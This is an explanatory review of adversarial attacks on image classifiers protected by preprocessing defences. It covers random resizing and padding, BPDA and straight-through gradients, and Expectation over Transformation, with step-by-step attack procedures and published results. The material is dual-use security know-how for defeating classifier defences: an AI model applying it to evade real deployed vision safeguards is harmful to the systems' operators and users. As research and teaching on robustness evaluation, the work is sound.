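To test resizing and padding separately, Xie and colleagues removed almost all the randomness. They enlarged 500 images to 330 by 330 pixels and padded them to 331 by 331, which leaves four possible positions for each picture. The attacker had to fool the network with the picture in the top left, top right and bottom left. The researchers then tested the resulting image in the bottom right.

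Against DeepFool, Inception-v3 had 0.9% accuracy on the three positions the attacker had used and 97.2% on the fourth. Against Carlini-Wagner, accuracy rose from 0.8% on the attacker's positions to 70.2% on the new one. FGSM perturbations mostly remained effective at the new position. At a limit of 10/255, accuracy was 34.5% on the attacker's positions and 38.8% on the new one.

In the resizing test, the attacker worked on the image at 330 pixels and the defense enlarged it to 331. This restored Inception-v3's accuracy to 99.4% against DeepFool and 97.8% against Carlini-Wagner, and every network's accuracy to at least 94.8% against either attack. Resizing also weakened FGSM, which padding had barely affected. Resizing looks like the stronger operation, but its attacker had only one pattern to work with, compared with three in the padding test.

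Xie and colleagues attribute these results to overfitting, which means that a solution fits the cases used to find it too closely to work on others. A many-step attack repeatedly adjusts its perturbation to one network's response to one exact arrangement of pixels, so changing the arrangement breaks the fit. One plausible mechanism is that the first filters in these networks are applied only at every second position, so a one-pixel shift changes which parts of the perturbation line up with them.

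Part of the effect has another explanation. DeepFool's images lie just past the boundary between two labels, so almost any disturbance might push them back. Xie and colleagues' tests of other random changes support this. When they brightened or darkened each image by a random amount of up to 32/255, without moving any pixels, Inception-v3's accuracy against DeepFool rose from 0% to 79.4%. Against Carlini-Wagner it rose only to 34.5%, compared with 96.9% for resizing and padding, so the exact arrangement of pixels seems to matter for that attack. Changing the brightness made almost no difference against FGSM.

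Both explanations concern only the perturbations that these attacks found. Another perturbation of the same size might work in all four positions. In the padding test, an attacker could have included the fourth position in the search, but the experiment's design did not allow it.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Before posting their paper, Xie and colleagues entered the defense in a competition that Google Brain organized for NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that teams submitted 91 programs for untargeted attacks, 65 for targeted attacks and 107 for defenses by October 1, 2017. The organizers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret images, then ran every defense on the results. For each batch of 100 images, they randomly set the L-infinity limit to 4, 8, 12 or 16 on the 0-to-255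 scale, and they allowed each program 500 seconds. A defense's score was the share of adversarial images it classified correctly, averaged over the attacks.

Xie and colleagues put their resizing and padding layers in front of the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2. They narrowed the sizes to between 310 and 330 pixels, which leaves 3,794 patterns, flipped the image half the time, and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns. The entry scored 0.924 and came second of the 107 defenses; the winner scored 0.953. The same network without the layers, which the organizers had included as a baseline, scored 0.773 and came 56th.

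Xie and colleagues say they faced 156 attacks, the number submitted. Judging by the raw scores, only 145 counted, because the organizers left out programs that failed to process every image.

None of these attacks was built against random resizing and padding. Attackers submitted their programs without being able to see or query the defenses, and Kurakin and colleagues describe the two layers as a module unknown to the attackers. Xie and colleagues argue in their slides that they still faced a white-box attack, because the underlying network was public and almost all the top attack teams had targeted it. This was a gray-box attack in Guo and colleagues' terms.

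Averaging over attacks also hides the most damaging ones. Kurakin and colleagues later computed each defense's accuracy against the attack that lowered it most. This was 25.2% for Xie's entry and 1.9% for the baseline, so the layers helped here too, but the highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from a defense that had finished 24th. Worst-case accuracy matters more for security than the average score because an attacker who can choose a method will choose one that works.

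Attacks improved within a year. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, tested Xie's entry on 1,000 images while preparing for a follow-up competition, which allowed changes of up to 32/255, twice the earlier maximum. FGSM perturbations computed on Inception-v3 fooled the entry on 14.6% of images, and the attack that won in 2017 fooled it on 71.5%. A network trained in advance to turn clean images into adversarial ones fooled it on 99.9%. None of these attacks computed gradients through the resizing and padding, although the last two used the entry's public network. The larger limit accounts for some of the errors, but the test did not measure how many.

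### Attacking all the patterns

Xie and colleagues recognized that the strongest attacker would consider every pattern the defense could draw. They dismissed this attack as "computationally impossible", arguing that making the defense fail under all 12,528 patterns at once would take extremely long and "may not even converge". They therefore gave their best-informed attacker only 21 patterns.

The argument about time depends on the attacker having to run the network on every pattern at every step. An attack of 1,000 steps would then need about 12.5 million gradient computations per image, or roughly 35 hours at 100 per second. That would be impractical for an experiment on thousands of images but feasible for an attacker who cared about one image.

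An attacker also doesn't need to fool the network on every pattern. In the main tests the defense drew one pattern per classification, so a perturbation that worked on 90% of draws would succeed 90% of the time. The attacker could look for such a perturbation using a random sample of patterns. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both of the competition's attack tracks, already did something similar there. His untargeted attack averaged gradients over a few random distortions of the image at each step. Kurakin and colleagues give its median running time as 421 seconds per 100 images, or about four seconds each.

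The doubt about convergence is more serious, because it implies that there may be no single small perturbation that fools the network under most patterns. If that were true, the defense would have made the classifier more robust, and faster computers would not help the attacker. Xie and colleagues did not test this, and their FGSM results were evidence against it. With perturbations limited to 10/255, Inception-v3 was 30.4% accurate on the attacker's 21 patterns and 32.8% accurate on patterns the defense drew at random, so perturbations made for a few patterns worked about as well on the rest. Athalye and colleagues later reduced accuracy to 0% by optimizing over the whole distribution of patterns.

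## How can an attacker follow a gradient through a step that has none?

Total variation minimization and quilting cause trouble at one particular point in the attacker's calculation. Write $z=g(x)$ for the preprocessed image that reaches the classifier. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker wants has two factors:

$$\nabla_x L(g(x),y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(z,y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The factor on the right is the classifier's gradient at the preprocessed image, which the attacker can compute by ordinary backpropagation. The factor $J_g(x)$, the preprocessor's Jacobian, lists how much each output value changes when each input value changes slightly. For random resizing and padding, the Jacobian is the matrix $A_t$, so the attacker can compute the whole product exactly.

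Quilting's output changes only in jumps, so its Jacobian is all zeros, except where two database patches are exactly equally close and the derivative doesn't exist. Multiplying the classifier's gradient by this Jacobian gives zero, so the attacker can't use the result to decide how to change the image.

Unlike quilting, total variation minimization has gradients that an attacker could use. Suppose the preprocessor keeps the first two pixels of a four-pixel gray strip, with values of 0.52 and 0.48, and drops the others. The rebuilt strip is a flat 0.50, the average of the kept values. Raising the first pixel to 0.53 raises the whole strip to 0.505, so every rebuilt pixel has a slope of 0.5 with respect to the first pixel and zero with respect to the dropped ones. For a photograph, these slopes are harder to compute because the attacker would have to backpropagate through as many as 1,000 sweeps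 of the solver. Athalye and colleagues warn that gradients computed through a long optimization loop can vanish or explode. They call both preprocessors non-differentiable, which is strictly true of quilting, but for total variation minimization is closer to saying that the gradients are impractical to compute.

The attacker could try to measure the slopes instead, by changing one input value at a time and recording how the output changes. For a 224 by 224 image, that means running the preprocessor at least 150,528 extra times per step. With quilting, the measured slope would also depend on the size of the change, because a tiny change would have no effect and a larger one might cause a sudden jump.

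### The straight-through approximation

Athalye and colleagues avoided the problem by using something the defenders had designed into the preprocessor. A defense of this kind has to preserve the picture, so $g(x) \approx x$. The function that returns its input unchanged, the identity, has a very simple derivative: each output pixel has a slope of 1 with respect to the same input pixel and 0 with respect to all the others. If the preprocessor is close to the identity, the attacker can try using the identity's derivative in place of the real one. The Jacobian then drops out of the formula, and at the current image $\hat{x}$

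$$\nabla_x L(g(x),y)\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_z L(z,y)\Big|_{z=g(\hat{x})}$$

At each step, the attacker runs the real preprocessor once on the current image, gives the result to the classifier, and backpropagates as far as the classifier's input. The attacker then uses that gradient to update the image as it was before preprocessing. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients are slightly wrong, so an attack may need more steps, but they found that the errors matter little over many steps.

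The method comes from research on training networks. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) compared four ways to get a gradient through artificial neurons that output only 0 or 1, whose derivative is also zero almost everywhere. One was to copy the gradient from the neuron's output to its input, as if the neuron had done nothing. They named this the straight-through estimator and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They noted that it is biased, meaning that its errors don't average out to zero, but that it has the right sign for a single layer of neurons.

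### One pixel and three patches

Suppose an image is a single gray pixel and the quilting database holds three one-pixel patches with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The attacker's pixel is 0.6, so quilting replaces it with 0.5. Suppose also that the classifier's loss rises with the brightness of the pixel it receives.

The true derivative is zero, because 0.59 and 0.61 also turn into 0.5. The straight-through approximation uses the classifier's slope at 0.5, which is positive, and applies it to the original pixel. With steps of 0.02, the attack proceeds as follows:

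| Step | Attacker's pixel | Pixel after quilting |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.8 |

The third step moves the pixel past 0.65, the midpoint between two patches, so the output jumps to 0.8. The attacker has changed the pixel by 0.06 and the classifier's input by 0.3.

The loss didn't change during the first two steps, so an attacker who stopped for lack of progress would have missed the jump. The approximation gives the attacker a direction but not the distance to the next jump. Here the jump was too far away for an attacker limited to changes of 0.031, who would have needed a pixel that started above about 0.62. If darkening the pixel had raised the loss instead, the attacker would have had to bring it below 0.35.

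### Any smooth substitute

An attacker cannot always substitute the identity function for the step when computing the gradient. Thermometer encoding, another of the ICLR 2018 defenses that Athalye and colleagues attacked, turns each color value into a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. The identity does not work here because the step turns one number into ten.

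Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is the general method. The attacker chooses any differentiable function $s$ that resembles the troublesome step, runs the real step forward, and uses the derivative of $s$ backward:

$$\nabla_x L(g(x),y) \approx J_s(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(z,y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The straight-through approximation is the case $s(x)=x$. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) instead reserves "straight-through" for a different estimator based on probabilities, and treats the identity version as one of many possible surrogates. An attacker can also use BPDA on a step in the middle of a network, or on a differentiable step whose gradient is unhelpful.

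Athalye and colleagues used the substitute $\min(\max(x-k/10,\,0),\,1)$ for the $k$-th digit of a ten-level thermometer code, where $x$ is the pixel value. For a pixel value of 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding these numbers up recovers the code. (In the paper they are rounded down, which would make every digit zero.) The substitute has a slope of 1 for each digit that is on and 0 for the rest.

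On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attack that the designers of thermometer encoding built to test their own defense left a network 50% accurate at a limit of 0.031. Even with its crude slope, BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at half that limit and to 0% at the full limit.

### Why the real preprocessor stays in the forward pass

When the substitute is the identity, using it in both the forward and backward passes amounts to attacking the undefended classifier. This is simpler than keeping the real preprocessor in the forward pass, but it is the gray-box attack that Guo and colleagues had already tried.

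Suppose the classifier gets the one-pixel image wrong whenever it receives a pixel brighter than 0.61. An attacker who leaves out quilting moves the pixel to 0.62, sees a mistake, and stops, but the defended system turns 0.62 into 0.5 and classifies the image correctly. An attacker who runs the real quilting step sees that the classifier still receives 0.5, and continues to 0.66.

Running the real step also lets the attacker take the classifier's gradient at an image the classifier will receive. An error in the substitute affects only the direction of the next update, so it can slow the attack or send it the wrong way, but it can't make a failed attack look successful.

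Athalye and colleagues report that using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes was "many times less effective" against thermometer encoding. It failed completely against PixelDefend, a defense that uses a generative model to turn each image into a more probable one nearby. They give no figures for these attempts. With the real preprocessor in the forward pass, they reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network protected by PixelDefend to 9%, compared with the 46% that PixelDefend's designers had claimed.

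The same approach is useful outside security. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes simulations that choose each random event exactly in the forward pass and compute gradients from a smoothed version of that choice. These gradients are also biased, but the optimization still works.

### Close functions can have very different slopes

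The derivation of the straight-through approximation assumes that if $g(x)$ is close to $x$, the derivative of $g$ must be close to the derivative of $x$, which doesn't follow. Rounding to the nearest thousandth changes no value by more than 0.0005, yet its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The function $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. An attacker who approximated this function by the identity would often move in exactly the wrong direction, at least for very small steps.

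Closeness does constrain the effect of larger changes. If a preprocessor never alters a value by more than $\delta$, then raising the input by $s$ raises the output by between $s-2\delta$ and $s+2\delta$. Once $s$ is more than $2\delta$, the output must rise too. This guarantee is not very useful here. In the three-patch database, $\delta$ is 0.15 for any pixel between 0.05 and 0.95, so it covers only changes above 0.3, about ten times the usual limit. The attack in the example needed a much smaller change because the pixel happened to start near a midpoint.

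A photograph has enough pixels that some will reliably cross a midpoint. If an attacker raises thousands of pixels by 0.03 each, and their starting values are spread evenly between midpoints 0.3 apart, about one pixel in ten crosses a midpoint and jumps by 0.3, while the rest don't change. The average change is 0.03, the same as without quilting. If the classifier adds up many small contributions, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, the total may rise about as much as it would for an undefended image. The identity can therefore roughly predict the effect on the whole picture even though it gets the change in every pixel wrong.

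This argument is only rough, because real patches have 75 values, so switching patches also makes changes the attacker didn't intend, and the starting values may not be evenly spread. Athalye and colleagues don't bound the error either. They justify the approximation mainly by showing that the attacks succeed.

### Which preprocessors the identity fits

If the preprocessor $g$ is differentiable, an attacker can check whether the straight-through approximation gives a direction that raises the loss. Let $c$ be the gradient of the classifier's loss at the preprocessed image, and let $J_g$ be the Jacobian of $g$. The approximation moves the original image in the direction $c$, which moves the preprocessed image in the direction $J_g c$ to first order, so the loss changes in proportion to $c^{\top}J_g c$. If this number is positive, a small enough step raises the loss, even if $J_g$ is far from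 the identity.

Suppose the preprocessor replaces four neighboring pixels with their average. Then $c^{\top}J_g c$ is $(c_1+c_2+c_3+c_4)^2/4$, which is never negative. With slopes of 3, −1, 1 and −1, it equals 1, so the attack makes progress. With slopes of 1, −1, 1 and −1, it is zero, and the attacker uses the allowance on a pattern that the averaging erases. For smoothing like this, substituting the identity for $J_g$ can waste effort but doesn't move the attack in the wrong direction.

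Suppose the preprocessor shifts a row of pixels one place to the right. No viewer would notice, but each slope now belongs to the pixel on the left of the one that the attacker changes. If the slopes alternate between 1 and −1, every change has the wrong sign and the attack lowers the loss. If the slopes vary slowly along the row, neighboring pixels have similar slopes and the shift barely weakens the attack. The effect depends on how far the preprocessor moves pixels compared with the distance over which the slopes change, which is hard to judge from whether the picture looks the same.

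*FenceBox* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) tested BPDA against 15 preprocessors, using 100 ImageNet photographs that Inception-v3 classified correctly, each with a randomly chosen target label. The table shows some of the results after 50 rounds of the attack, in percent.

| Preprocessor | What it does | Accuracy | Images given the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | Rounds colors to eight levels | 0 | 100 |
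| Pixel deflection | Replaces some pixels with near neighbors | 4 | 90 |
| Glass blur | Blurs, and swaps pixels a short distance apart | 6 | 78 |
| Random JPEG compression | Compresses at a random quality | 28 | 44 |
| Random padding | Enlarges the image and pads it at random | 67 | 4 |
| Elastic transform | Bends the image | 71 | 0 |
| Affine transformation | Shifts, rotates and scales the image | 82 | 0 |

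Roughly as expected, BPDA did very well against preprocessors that leave most pixels in place and badly against those that move the whole picture. Glass blur also moves pixels, but only slightly, and BPDA still succeeded on most images.

The test doesn't isolate displacement, however, because the last three preprocessors also draw a new random transformation every time, and the attack didn't average over the draws. The high accuracies also don't show that these are good defenses, since a poor substitute in the attack makes a defense look better than it is. Shifting, rotating and scaling have ordinary derivatives, so an attacker has no reason to use the identity for them. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found BPDA far weaker than exact gradients against a defense built from many random transformations.

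### Preprocessors built to defeat BPDA

If BPDA depends on $g(x)$ being close to $x$, defenders might stop the attack with a preprocessor that breaks this condition, provided the classifier can still recognize the result.

*FenceBox* includes one such design, called random distortion over grids. It lays a grid over the image, stretches or squeezes the spaces between the lines by random amounts of up to 33%, and moves the pixels to match, losing more than a fifth of them. Inception-v3 still classified 95% of the clean test images correctly. When Qiu and colleagues attacked the defense using BPDA with an RMS distortion of up to 0.05, the attack produced the target label for only 1% of images.

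That limit was generous, at ten times the distortion Athalye and colleagues had allowed against Guo's defenses. But the success rate makes the defense look stronger than it was, because accuracy in the same test fell to 52%. The attack caused mistakes on nearly half of the images, but couldn't make the model choose a particular wrong label. In the same paper, Qiu and colleagues report that averaging gradients over random draws brought accuracy with this preprocessor below 20%. They recommended combining several transformations. Their later paper, *An Efficient Preprocessing-Based Approach to Mitigate Advanced Adversarial Attacks* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), proposes a single lightweight preprocessor based on three properties that they think a good defense should have.

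*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) independently tested feature distillation, a modified form of JPEG compression that resisted BPDA better than the other compression methods in *FenceBox*. The attacker queries the defended system and trains a separate network on its outputs, which requires no derivative of the preprocessor. On CIFAR-10, the defense did about as well as no defense or worse, apart from a gain of 13.8% in one setting. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it always did worse than no defense. These images are tiny compared with ImageNet photographs, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests that a defense can resist BPDA and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

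In *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, Xiao and Zheng (2019) use a preprocessor that runs an adversarial attack against a second network, changing each value by up to 0.2. The classifier learns to recognize the heavily altered images. Each step of this internal attack includes a sign function and a clipping operation, neither of which has a useful derivative. When Xiao and Zheng replaced these with smooth substitutes, BPDA worked against a preprocessor of one or two steps but found hardly any adversarial examples when there were more than four. They think the errors build up because each step multiplies in another wrong derivative. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from attacks they ran on their own defense.

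The best evidence that breaking the condition may not be enough comes from ME-Net, a 2019 defense that closely resembles total variation minimization. It deletes pixels at random and estimates the missing values with matrix methods. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked it on CIFAR-10 in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, using the identity as the substitute and a limit of 8/255. With a single random mask per step, the attack left 35% accuracy, the same figure the defenders had found. Averaging over 40 masks lowered it to 15%.

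Tramèr and colleagues checked whether ME-Net's output was close to its input only after they had attacked it. In the version they attacked, it wasn't close, because the matrix step did almost nothing and the classifier received images with most of the holes still in them. The attack had worked anyway, probably because the pixels that survive deletion stay where they were, so their gradients still point the right way. They then tried a more faithful derivative, computing the exact gradient through the deletion step and using the identity only for the matrix step, but this attack did slightly worse.

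## How can an attacker beat randomness it cannot predict?

Tramèr and colleagues used Expectation over Transformation (EOT) when they averaged over ME-Net's random masks. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced EOT to make adversarial examples that still work when viewed through a camera, rather than to break a defense.

An attacker who prints an adversarial image can't control the angle, distance or lighting at which someone photographs it, and perturbations from the standard attacks often stop working when these change. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues therefore looked for a single perturbation that would work across the whole range of views. They 3D-printed a turtle with its color pattern altered to make Inception-v3 classify it as a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the network labeled it a rifle 82 times, a turtle twice,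 and something else 16 times. They also made a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, and the network labeled it that way in 59 of 100 photographs.

A random defense and a camera pose the same problem for an attacker. Either one alters the image before the network classifies it, and the attacker knows the range of possible alterations but not which one will occur. The turtle paper first appeared in July 2017, more than three months before the paper by Xie and colleagues, which doesn't cite it.

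### Optimizing for the average

A standard targeted attack maximizes the probability of the target label for one image. EOT maximizes the average log-probability over all the transformations that the image might go through:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(y_{\text{target}}\mid t(x'))\right]$$

Here $T$ is the distribution of transformations, $t$ is one transformation drawn from it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over draws. The perturbation also has to stay small. For the turtle, the designers limited the average color difference between the altered and unaltered objects as they would appear on camera. Against random resizing and padding, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner limited the change to the submitted image itself, because that is what the attacker controls.

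If the target label's average log-probability over the random transformations is close to zero, the attack succeeds on nearly all of them. A log-probability can't be higher than zero, so a very good score on one transformation can't make up for a bad score on another. Suppose the average is −0.01. Every transformation that gives the target label a probability below one half has a log-probability below −0.69, so such transformations can make up at most 1.4% of the draws. On all the others, the target label has more than half of the probability and the network predicts it. The attacker can therefore optimize the average alone, without checking each of the 12,528 patterns of resizing and padding.

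### Averaging gradients

To improve an average by gradient steps, the attacker needs the gradient of the average, which equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[L(t(x))\right]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\nabla_x L(t(x))\right]$$

$L$ can be any objective that the attacker can differentiate. For random resizing and padding, the average is a weighted sum of 12,528 terms, so this is just the rule that the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. The attacker can already compute the exact gradient for any single pattern, and can estimate the average from $m$ random ones:

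$$\hat{g}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(t_j(x)),\qquad t_1,\dots,t_m\sim T$$

Suppose a defense chooses between two transformations with equal probability. The gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to a certain pixel is +3 under the first and −1 under the second. An attacker who draws one transformation and follows its gradient will move the pixel the wrong way half the time. The average gradient is +1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. This slightly weakens the attack under the second transformation but strengthens it three times as much under the first.

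The attacker could compute both gradients if there were only two transformations, but with thousands, the attacker has to estimate the average gradient from a sample, which introduces some error. If the gradients of individual draws have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ (2 in the example), the sum of $m$ independent draws has a variance of $m\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $m$ divides the variance by $m^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/m$, so the typical error of the estimate is $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$.

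| Draws averaged | Typical error | Chance that the estimate has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.5% |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.3% |

Halving the error takes four times as many draws. But the number of possible transformations doesn't appear in the formula, just as the sample size an opinion poll needs hardly depends on the country's population. Thirty draws would give an equally good estimate for a defense with a billion patterns if the gradients had the same spread.

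An attacker who uses only the sign of each gradient, as in FGSM, has to average the gradients before taking the sign. Gradients of +3 and −1, for example, have signs of +1 and −1, which average to zero and give no direction. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) uses the sign of the averaged gradient in its formula for an L-infinity attack.

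According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), tests of random defenses typically used about 10 to 30 random draws. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found 10 enough against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons in the network, and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

### The attack on random resizing and padding

Gao and colleagues, who replicated the attack from its official code, list it as 1,000 steps with 30 draws per step. The attacker starts from the original image, picks a target label, and then repeats the following:

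1. Draw 30 new combinations of size and position from the distribution that the defense uses.
2. Resize and pad the current image in each of these 30 ways, and run the network on all the results.
3. For each one, backpropagate through the network, the padding and the resizing to get a gradient for the original 299 by 299 pixels.
4. Average the 30 gradients.
5. Move the image a step in the direction that makes the target label more probable on average.
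6. Project the image back to the limit, so that no value differs from the original by more than 0.031 or falls outside the range from 0 to 1.

Over 1,000 steps, the attack makes 30,000 draws from the 12,528 possible patterns. If it draws them with the same probabilities as the defense, about 3,000 patterns will on average never come up. Most of these are at the smallest sizes, where the image has the most possible positions and each position is rare. Missing them does little harm, because a missed pattern often differs from a drawn one by only a one-pixel shift, and no step requires every pattern.

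Sampling makes the attack practical, though Xie and colleagues had ruled it out. At 100 gradient computations per second, the 30,000 needed for each image take five minutes. Running every pattern at every step would take about 35 hours. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also argued that a defense does not make a classifier more robust merely by slowing an attack, for example from one second to ten.

### Why 21 fixed patterns fell short

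The strongest attack that Xie and colleagues tried used 21 patterns, only nine fewer than the 30 that EOT uses at each step. The main difference is that the 21 patterns stayed the same throughout the attack.

A pixel's gradient might be +2 under half of the defense's patterns and −2 under the other half, so that changing the pixel achieves nothing on average. If the attacker averages the gradient over only 21 patterns, the result can't be exactly zero, because 21 is odd. It will typically be about 0.35 in one direction or the other. If the attacker uses the same 21 patterns at every step, the error favors the same direction each time, and the attacker keeps pushing the pixel that way. This helps the attack on those 21 patterns but not on average over the full set. An image has 268,203 values to adjust, so many such gains can add up to a perturbation that works perfectly on the attacker's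 patterns and poorly on others.

The attacker draws new random patterns at every step, so the error in the estimated gradient changes direction at random. If a pixel's true average gradient is near zero, the changes to it mostly cancel over many steps, while a pixel with a true average of +1 keeps moving the same way. The accumulated perturbation therefore consists mainly of changes that help the attack across the whole distribution of random patterns.

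An attacker can reuse some of the random patterns from one step to the next. For the 3D objects, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues averaged over a batch of 40 poses at each step, but rendering a pose took so much computation that they reused up to 80% of the batch in the next step. They drew at least eight new poses each time, so a long run still covered thousands of poses.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner concluded that the 21-pattern attack had overfitted. The results for the many-step Carlini-Wagner attack fit this conclusion, since its perturbations often failed on new patterns. ResNet-v2-101's accuracy was 1.0% on the attacker's patterns and 74.3% on randomly drawn ones, an even wider gap than Inception-v3's. Some of the gap may arise because the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, and one that is only just large enough for the attacker's patterns can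 easily fail on a new one.

But overfitting doesn't explain the 32.8% that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner quote for the defenders' strongest attack. That figure comes from FGSM, which takes only one step and did about equally well on both sets of patterns. EOT improved on FGSM by taking many steps, and improved on the many-step attacks by changing the patterns. Neither paper separates the two effects by running the same attack, at the same limit, once with fixed patterns and once with new ones. Gao and colleagues later questioned whether the attacker needed to average within each step.

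### What the attack achieved

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception-v3 with the resizing and padding layers in place, using 1,000 randomly selected ImageNet images. With perturbations limited to 0.031, they achieved 100% targeted success and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%.

The two accuracy figures come from different tests, but most of the differences made the new test easier for the defense. The 32.8% was measured with a limit of 10/255, or 0.039, and the new attack's limit was about a fifth lower. The new attack also had to produce a label chosen at random from ImageNet's thousand, while FGSM only had to cause some mistake. Xie and colleagues used only images that the network originally classified correctly, but this difference doesn't matter because the new attack reduced accuracy to zero.

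A random defense might classify an adversarial image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran the defended classifier ten times on each image and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong every time. A perturbation that works on 90% of runs would pass this test only 35% of the time, and one that works on 99% would pass 90% of the time. They report that attacks on stochastic activation pruning reduced accuracy to 0% under the ordinary count, but only to "below 10%" under this stricter one.

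Random resizing and padding produced no correct classifications in 10,000 runs, ten on each of 1,000 adversarial images. If each run drew its pattern independently, the average chance that a random draw would give a correct classification was probably below about 0.03%.

*Stochastic Security* offers another safeguard against mistaking luck for success. It defines the defended classifier by its average output over all random draws, and asks attackers to use enough draws to approximate that average before they claim to have fooled it. A defender can also approximate this average by combining many predictions per image, as Xie's competition entry did with 30. This makes the output more stable but less random. With enough predictions, the classifier becomes a fixed function whose gradient the attacker can estimate by sampling.

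The result also settles Xie and colleagues' doubt about convergence. For every test image, there was a perturbation within 0.031 that fooled the network on nearly all of the random patterns. The 21-pattern attack had failed to find these perturbations.

### When averaging is not enough

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues say EOT fails when the limit on the perturbation is too small, as with any attack, or when the range of transformations is too large. Their extreme example is a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. No perturbation could survive that, but the classifier couldn't recognize anything afterward either. A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. For instance, the perturbation can be smaller if it only has to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees than if it has to survive rotation, shifting and resizing together.

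Random resizing and padding covers a much narrower range of changes than EOT had already handled. In tests on flat images, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues scaled each picture by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, moved it around the frame, changed its brightness and added noise. They made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images and tested each under 1,000 random transformations, and on average the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time. They penalized visible color differences instead of limiting the perturbation to 0.031, so the perturbations aren't directly comparable, but the result gave good reason to doubt that a 10% change of size would stop an attacker.

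A defense could still slow EOT down by using transformations that produce more conflicting gradients. Suppose the pixel's gradient were +2.1 under one transformation and −1.9 under the other. The average would be only 0.1, and the attacker would need 400 draws to bring the typical error down to that level. To stop the attack altogether, the transformations would have to differ so much that no perturbation within the limit worked on most of them.

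## What happened when both techniques were used against image reconstruction?

Guo and colleagues had proposed five transformations, and Athalye and colleagues chose an attack for each based on what made its gradient hard to compute. Random cropping is differentiable, so averaging over random draws (EOT) was enough. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction are not differentiable, but they involve no randomness, so they required only BPDA, with the identity function replacing the transformation on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues combined both techniques against total variation minimization and quilting, which are random and not differentiable.

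### The combined attack

Let $g_r$ be the preprocessor with a particular set of random choices $r$, meaning one mask for total variation minimization or one list of selected patches for quilting. For attacks measured by L2 distance, Athalye and colleagues use Carlini and Wagner's formulation, which penalizes distortion instead of setting a hard limit. With random reconstruction included, the attacker looks for the image $x'$ that minimizes

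$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\mathbb{E}_r\left[L(g_r(x'),t)\right]$$

Here $t$ is the target label, $L$ is small when the classifier gives that label a high probability, and $c$ sets how much distortion the attacker will accept to get it. Starting from the original photograph, the attacker repeats these steps:

1. Draw $m$ new sets of random choices and run the real preprocessor on the current image with each, which gives $m$ different reconstructions.
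2. Run the classifier on every reconstruction and backpropagate as far as the classifier's input.
3. Treat each of these gradients as if it were the gradient for the attacker's own image, and average them:

$$\hat{g}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_z L(z,t)\Big|_{z=g_{r_j}(x')}$$

4. Add the gradient of the distortion penalty, so that the full direction is $2(x'-x)+c\,\hat{g}$, and move the image a short step against it.
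5. Clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

If the finished image is too far from the original, the attacker lowers $c$ and tries again. Athalye and colleagues give no value of $m$ for this attack. They say the choice of optimizer matters far less than taking many steps.

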